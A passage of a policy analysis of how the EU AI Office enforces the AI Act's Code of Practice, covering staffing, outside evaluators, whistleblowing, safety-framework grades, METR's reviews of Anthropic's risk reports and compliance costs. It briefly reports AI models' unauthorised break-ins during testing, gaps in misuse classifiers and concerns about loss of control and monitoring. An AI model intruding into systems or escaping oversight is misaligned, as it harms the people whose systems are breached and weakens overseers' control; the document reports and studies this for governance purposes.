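Larkfield should check what it says in informal dialogues with care similar to that it takes over replies to formal requests. Article 101 isn't clear on whether the fine for misleading information covers only those replies, and the AI Office can compare them with Larkfield's informal statements either way.

### Who reads the answers

The published staff numbers differ partly because they count different groups. In a June 2026 reply to a member of the European Parliament, Virkkunen said the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The Next Web counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates the most advanced models. At the end of July, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026)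 reported that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in late September the New York Times still put the safety unit's staff at about 40. The unit would have had nearly 80 if all 38 new staff had joined it, but they may work in other units or may not have started by then. About 40 is therefore the best estimate of how many people can judge an answer about systemic risk. That is roughly three to eight people for each of the 5 to 15 providers that the Code's drafters expected.

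The AI Office probably has enough staff to read the answers. If 30 companies each send 300 pages, and one person can check 30 pages a day, checking them all takes 300 days of work, or a month and a half for a team of ten. Testing takes much more work. If five people need 20 working days to evaluate a model for one risk, covering the Code's four risks takes 400 days of work. Ten models would take 4,000, nearly half of what 40 people can do in a year. Since the AI Office can order a developer to reduce a risk only after an evaluation, its capacity to test limits how often it can issue such orders.

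Five members of the European Parliament warned the Commission in May that the AI Office's resources weren't keeping pace with its tasks. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited by Christoph, recommends at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models.

#### Outside experts

The Scientific Panel advises on how to classify and evaluate models. According to the European Commission, the panel's 60 independent members serve in a personal capacity for renewable two-year terms, and most work in academia. The panel can issue formal alerts about systemic risks, which can lead to an evaluation, and it can ask the Commission to request information from a provider. The AI Office has separately appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing.

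On 9 October, the panel held a special meeting to discuss loss of control, whether humans can still monitor models, and AI that improves itself. Its members raised the concern that many incidents may go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Euronews report. If they are right, questionnaires are of limited use, because a company can't describe an incident it hasn't noticed.

The Commission can appoint panel members directly to evaluate a model, or hire other experts through an open call. In either case, it must consider their independence, including any contracts with that provider or any other over at least the previous 12 months. This may rule out some of the most experienced people. For example, Apollo Research has an agreement to assess OpenAI's models, and its co-founder Marius Hobbhahn sits on the panel. The rule doesn't automatically exclude him, but the Commission would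 have to weigh the connection. As developers work with more outside evaluators, the Commission has fewer without such ties to choose from.

#### Complaints and whistleblowers

The AI Office can learn what a provider chose to leave out through its whistleblower tool, its complaint tool and its channel for companies that build on other developers' models. If Larkfield wrote that its evaluators had full access for 20 days, an engineer could report that they had it for nine, and the AI Office would know which records to request. According to McNeil, the Commission also reserves the right to interview a company's staff during an investigation.

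The tools work best for facts that someone can document. A report that includes a date, a model version and the name of a skipped test could help the AI Office ask a precise question, but a report that "management doesn't care about safety" gives it little to follow up. The tools also create more work for the same AI Office staff, who have to separate serious reports from customers' complaints about their chatbots.

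### Decisions so far

By early December 2026, the Commission had not announced any fines, Article 93 orders or formal proceedings against providers of general-purpose models. On 11 September, Regnier reminded companies that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases and where necessary". Cornelißen thinks the Commission had not publicly mentioned recalls in connection with specific incidents before.

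Critics want more enforcement. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, quoted by Soares, called the requests a necessary first step but said they were not enough on their own to enforce the Act. Axel Voss, a conservative member of the European Parliament, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.

Four months without a decision is not unusual for the Commission. Christoph compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. The DSA's rules for the largest platforms began to apply in August 2023. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months, but none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year.

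The first decision under the AI Act may well be about a missing training-content summary, since anyone can check whether a company has published one. A case about the summer's break-ins would be much harder, because the Commission would first have to establish that the Act covers models in testing.

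## Does this work improve risk management or mainly produce paperwork?

A company writes much the same Model Report whether or not the test results changed its plans, so counting documents doesn't answer this question. It is more useful to look for things that happened because of the work:

- The company delayed, changed or cancelled a release, or stopped developing a model, because the risk was too high.
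- It added a safeguard, or repaired one that had failed.
- It found a danger earlier than it otherwise would have.
- An outsider showed that its assessment was wrong, and the company corrected it.

Judging by public accounts, the clearest examples of risk management from 2026 had causes other than EU law. OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra and strengthened its security after the model reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks set by the company's voluntary policy. Anthropic found its models' intrusions because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. METR disputed part of Anthropic's August risk report under an agreement with the company.

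### Changes that probably trace back to the EU

Developers were preparing for the Code, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act at the same time, so an improvement in a safety policy could come from any of them or from none. The EU's effect is easier to isolate where the Code requires something that SB 53 doesn't. Manipulation is a good candidate. Anthropic has added it to the summary of its compliance framework, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) credits Google DeepMind with adding it to its own framework. The EU rules are a likely reason for both changes.

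So far, these are changes in documents. They would amount to better risk management if a company tested a model for manipulation, found it too capable and changed the model or its release. The EU rules very probably prompted OpenAI's summary of its training content, which is dated four days before enforcement began, but the summary doesn't make the model less dangerous.

The AI Office may get better evidence. In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response to the year's incidents, Uuk reports. The public may never see the answers. If the AI Office persuaded a company to add a safeguard during an informal dialogue, neither would have to announce it. A lack of public examples after four months of enforcement is therefore weak evidence that the rules have no effect.

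A company can collect the missing evidence about itself by recording, at each release, what it planned before the assessment and what it did afterwards. If 20 of Larkfield's assessments in a row changed nothing, either all the plans were sound or the assessments were too weak to find the flaws. If one plan in ten has a serious flaw, the chance that all 20 were sound is 12% (0.9^20), so Larkfield should suspect the assessments.

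Rules that repeat a company's existing promises can also help by preventing it from becoming less careful later, though this is hard to observe because nothing new happens. Anthropic has described much of its compliance framework as "an evolution of practices we've followed for years", which suggests that the law changed little at Anthropic at first. But the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if they approached their red lines, in some cases making a pause depend on what competitors do. The Code's rule against proceeding still applies to the three that signed it, and the AI Office accepts arguments based on competitors' models only in exceptional circumstances.

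### What the Code's design can and can't force

#### Developers choose their own tiers

The rule against going ahead when the risk is unacceptable is the part of the Code most likely to change what happens to a model. Its weakness is that developers decide what is unacceptable. Larkfield's model, which solved 38% of the hacking challenges, needs stronger safeguards only because Larkfield set its limit at 35%. If the limit were 60%, the company could release the same model without those safeguards and still follow its own rule.

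The counterargument is that a self-chosen limit is still better than none. When the Code came out, CSET described acceptable risk thresholds as "almost universally undefined", so developers could wait until release to decide how much risk to take. If a developer has a written limit, its board, its staff and the AI Office can see when it changes. The AI Office also receives every signatory's Framework, so it can ask why Larkfield's limit is so much higher than a competitor's. This comparison works only if the companies use similar tests. If Larkfield uses eight-hour challenges and its competitor uses simulated company networks, it is hard to tell which limit is stricter.

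#### A justification can fail without anyone noticing

The requirement that a Model Report list conditions of failure is strong because later facts can prove the company wrong, but someone has to check those conditions. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company report of the same name, notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen a model's conversations for misuse. Anthropic hadn't noticed the gap earlier, and it retroactively raised its rating of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

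A Model Report written during those eleven months could have described the classifiers' design accurately and still have been wrong about the protection they gave. To avoid this, Larkfield could test its filters every day with a set of forbidden requests and alert an engineer whenever one gets through. The disclosure also counts in favour of written reports, since Anthropic recorded an embarrassing failure in a document it published.

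#### Much depends on the word "appropriate"

The Future of Life Institute (2025) summarises Measure 5.1 as a commitment to "appropriate" safety mitigations throughout a model's lifecycle, but a company could describe whatever it already does as appropriate. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) reviews more than 40 laws, standards and codes from several countries and finds that they prescribe the structure of risk assessments in detail but give too little guidance on how to carry them out.

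More precise rules would go out of date quickly. According to the commentary on Anthropic's report, the company's models now score so high on its best task-based tests of automated research that the tests can't measure further progress. If the Code had prescribed those tests in 2025, a company could comply today by running them and learn almost nothing. Instead, the Code requires state-of-the-art methods, so the company has to find harder tests. The AI Office can also clarify vague terms over time, as it has with the division of responsibilities.

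Guidance written for compliance staff can itself mislead them. The overview by Kyrychenko and colleagues describes the Framework's "trigger points" as compute thresholds that bring additional legal duties, but in the Code they are the points at which a company runs quick tests on its model. A compliance officer who relied on the overview might record the training compute and never schedule the tests.

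#### The regulator is small

A signatory has to review whether its Framework is adequate as well as whether it has followed it, but the company does this review itself, and the AI Office has only about 40 people who could judge the result. In an open letter described by Uuk, three organisations, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell warned EU leaders that the most demanding obligations rely on providers' self-declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims, for example about compute use and evaluation results.

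A small regulator can check a few cases thoroughly and rely on the threat of penalties for the rest. The random samples in the Model Report make this easier, because an official can see how a test went instead of relying on the company's description. Questions about monitoring and outside testing, like those in the AI Office's first information requests, also help, because a company can't answer them well without having done the work.

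#### Most of the documents are secret

CSET argued that the Code's limited disclosure significantly reduces public scrutiny of companies' safety practices. The argument for secrecy is that a company can be more candid with a regulator that must protect its secrets than with an audience that includes competitors and attackers. Both points seem right. Secrecy probably improves the documents, but it also leaves very few people able to judge their quality.

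### What the published frameworks look like to outside graders

The Summer 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index graded nine developers on 37 indicators in six areas. One area is the quality of their published safety frameworks, judged on how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks and who is responsible for managing them. Seven experts graded the companies against fixed standards, and the Future of Life Institute averaged their grades.

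| Company | What it signed | Grade for safety frameworks | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Whole Code | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | Whole Code | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Whole Code | C | C |
| Meta | Nothing | C- | D+ |
| xAI | Safety and Security chapter | D | F |
| Z.ai | Nothing | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | Nothing | D- | D- |
| DeepSeek | Nothing | F | F |
| Mistral | Whole Code | F | F |

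On a scale from 0 (F) to 4 (A), the five signatories average 1.6 for their frameworks and the other four about 0.8. This doesn't show that signing helped, because the three companies with the best grades had safety policies long before the Code existed. Meta refused to sign and still got a better grade (C-) than Mistral (F), which signed the whole Code.

Mistral's grade is hard to interpret because the Code allows a company to keep most of its Framework confidential. The Future of Life Institute recommends that Mistral publish a full framework. Mistral may have given the AI Office a good framework that the graders never saw, or it may not have a good one. The same uncertainty applies to xAI. The Institute found no procedure in xAI's published policy that connects a threshold breach to a deployment decision, although the Code requires xAI to have one.

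According to the Index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached. This is fairly good evidence that the laws affected the documents. But the Institute found that the frameworks have "weak teeth" because some lack quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits or clear authority to make decisions.

Of the three weaknesses, only the missing thresholds would clearly conflict with the Code, which requires measurable tiers. The Code includes internal and external assurance only "if available" and doesn't settle who can stop a release, so a company could follow it in full and keep the other two weaknesses. For example, the Institute wants Google DeepMind to specify which internal body could halt a deployment independently of the executives, but a Framework might satisfy Commitment 8 without specifying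 this.

The Index has several limits as evidence about the EU rules:

- It stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, two months before enforcement began and six days after OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework.
- It relies on public information and on survey answers from five of the nine companies, and the Institute can't verify what the companies claim.
- The Institute admits that its focus on practices that companies can document may undervalue safety culture. The grades therefore partly reward good paperwork, which is the very thing in question.
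- The Institute campaigns for stricter AI policy, and one of the seven graders heads Encode, the advocacy group that criticised OpenAI over Astra. The panel also includes academics with no such role.

Changes in the grades over time don't settle whether this work improves risk management either. Since the winter 2025 edition, Meta's overall grade has risen from D to D+, OpenAI's has fallen from C+ to C, and xAI's has fallen from D to F. The Institute has added two indicators and one grader since then, so the small changes mean little. But xAI's drop is large, and it came in the first year after the company signed the safety chapter.

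The Future of Life Institute's earlier comparison of companies' policies with the Code (2025) helps separate the Code's effects from what companies were already doing. It used OpenAI and Anthropic policies from April and May 2025, before the final Code came out. Where those policies already matched a measure, the final Code can't have caused the match, although earlier drafts were in circulation. The comparison shows that many of the measures had precedents, but it can't show how thoroughly a company carried them out, because the same policy wording can describe a week of serious testing or a questionnaire completed in an afternoon.

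### An outside correction under a voluntary policy

In autumn 2026, METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August report and disputed one of the company's judgements. These reviews are a rare public example of an outsider checking a developer's reasoning about risk.

Anthropic almost certainly didn't write its *Risk Report* (2026) for the EU. The report explains changes to the voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, which is separate from the framework Anthropic uses for legal compliance. It also covers some unreleased models, for which the Code doesn't yet require a Model Report. Anthropic may still reuse parts of the report for the AI Office.

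One section discusses how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. This matters for systemic risk because models that help build their successors leave people less time to find and fix problems. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version that METR read, where Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

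METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models it had on 15 July was low. But METR thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's own early warning threshold already. Its correction was modest, finding only that Anthropic's public wording understated how close the company was to that threshold.

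METR's own estimate is uncertain too. Most of its team judged that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. The team worked from records and interviews and did not try the unreleased models. METR acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal" because Anthropic redacted so much of the evidence.

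Anthropic seems to have taken the criticism reasonably well. According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In an earlier review of the February report, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. The August report addressed the speed-up directly and updated the threshold for automated research. METR's objection may have contributed to these changes, though Anthropic had good reasons of its own to look at the problem.

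*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was less thorough. The reviewers worked only from the text of the internal report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or redacted any part of it, but redacted nothing. When METR reviewed the section on research, it had access to benchmark scores for unreleased models, training metrics and Anthropic's researchers from 12 August to 29 October.

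The AI Office receives the Model Report without redactions, so it could notice a similar difference between a company's private estimate and its public summary. Judging whether the estimate is right would be much harder. METR needed eleven weeks of access and conversations with the people who produced the numbers, and it published its view nearly four months after the date of the models it assessed. The Code's external evaluators might not settle the question either, because they have to test the model but the Code doesn't require them to check the company's whole argument for releasing it.

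### The precedent of the large platforms

The EU uses a similar approach for online platforms. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce the systemic risks they create. Hacker and colleagues list four categories of risk: illegal content, harm to fundamental rights, harm to public debate and elections, and harm to minors and public well-being. Like AI developers, the platforms make the first assessment of their own risks.

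The DSA is stricter than the Code in two respects. Platforms must pay for an independent compliance audit at least once a year, which the Code doesn't require of its signatories. They must also publish their risk assessments and audit reports, with confidential parts removed, while signatories publish at most a summary.

Researchers have nevertheless found serious problems with the platform rules, which Hacker and colleagues review. The DSA doesn't define systemic risk, and critics argue that its open-ended list lets political pressure and negotiation with the platforms determine the meaning. Loi, Fabbri and Ferrario describe a "convergence problem" in which experts from different fields can legitimately model the same risk in incompatible ways, and neither regulators nor platforms have a principled way to choose between the results. Two platforms could each file a complete assessment of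 how they affect an election and reach opposite but defensible conclusions.

An auditor can confirm that a platform assessed the risk to elections and followed its own procedure, but without an agreed method, the auditor can hardly establish that the platform's conclusion is correct. The platform also pays the auditor, so the worries about the independence of AI evaluators apply here too.

The comparison suggests that the Code will work better for some risks than for others. Testers can observe whether a model breaks into a simulated network, and another team can repeat the test. Manipulation is much more like the platforms' problem with elections, because people change their minds for many reasons and experts disagree about how to measure a model's influence. A Model Report could therefore contain useful evidence on cyberattacks but little more than opinion on manipulation.

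Other scholars use "risk theatre" to describe the possibility that the AI Act's duties create an appearance of strong safety governance while the risks remain poorly defined. Hacker and colleagues think the DSA identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act does, which makes the older law more than a cautionary example. Most of the work they review analyses legal concepts. It offers good reasons to expect weak risk assessments but doesn't measure whether platforms became safer after they started writing such assessments.

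The most useful lesson from the DSA may be its rule that platforms publish their risk assessments. Researchers who doubt an assessment can read it, compare it with another platform's and point out what is missing. Nobody outside the AI Office can do this with complete Model Reports.

### What the work costs

#### Staff time

Compliance would cost Larkfield roughly €1 million, assuming 1,000 days of work at €1,000 a day. Testing a model for the Code's four risks would take 400 of those days, as in the estimate for the AI Office, and everything else, from the compute forecast to the incident reports, would take 600.

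Larkfield's training run of 65 days on 16,000 chips uses 25 million chip-hours, which cost €50 million at €2 an hour. The compliance work adds 2% to that. A smaller developer whose run only just reaches 10^25 FLOP would pay about €14 million for chips, and the same work would add 7%. That is a real disadvantage, but unlikely to keep a company that can afford the chips out of the market.

Only part of this cost comes from the EU rules. A careful developer would test for cyberattacks anyway, and other laws require some of the same documents. But complying with several laws can cost more than complying with one. Hacker and colleagues review concerns in the literature that overlapping rules on systemic risk could lead to duplicate or conflicting assessments and might hold back innovation. Kyrychenko and colleagues add that a single decision by an AI system can break several laws, so a company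 may face several penalties for the same mistake.

#### Delay

Delaying a launch can cost more than paying the staff. If Larkfield expects its new model to bring in €100 million a year, a two-week delay costs up to €3.8 million. Someone under pressure to save money would therefore save more by shortening the tests than by skipping the report.

To deter a company from cutting testing, the expected fine must exceed what the company would gain. Larkfield's maximum fine is €15 million, so if it cared only about money, it would cut two weeks of testing unless it thought the chance of receiving the maximum fine was above about 25%. For a larger company that faces the 3% limit and earns half its turnover from the new model, the chance would have to exceed 64%.

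Real companies also fear recalls, lawsuits and losing customers, and many of their staff care about safety for its own sake. But based on the figures, fines alone probably won't make a company test properly if the AI Office can examine only a few models a year.

#### Later releases in Europe

CSET thinks developers are unlikely to train separate models for different jurisdictions because training is so expensive. The Code's benefits would therefore spread beyond Europe. But a developer can release the same model on different dates in different jurisdictions. If Larkfield released its coding agent in Canada in June and in the EU in August, EU customers would lose two months of use.

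Such a delay improves safety only if Larkfield uses the time to test the model or add safeguards. If it is only waiting for a signature on the Model Report, criminals outside Europe can still use the agent against European hospitals. A late European release is therefore poor evidence that the rules work unless the model also changed.

#### Smaller providers

Most small providers never reach the systemic-risk threshold, so they face only the documentation and copyright duties. These seem manageable, since small open-source teams published good summaries of their training content before OpenAI did. For the summaries at least, differences in money or staff don't explain which providers complied.

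#### The testers' attention

Compliance work is most likely to harm safety by taking time from the few people who can test the models. If Larkfield's five testers spend a quarter of the year describing model versions, filling in forms and answering letters, the company loses the work of more than one full-time tester, which is hard to replace because qualified evaluators are scarce. Larkfield should therefore have compliance staff do those tasks from existing records, and ask the testers to write only about what they tested, what they found and how sure they are.
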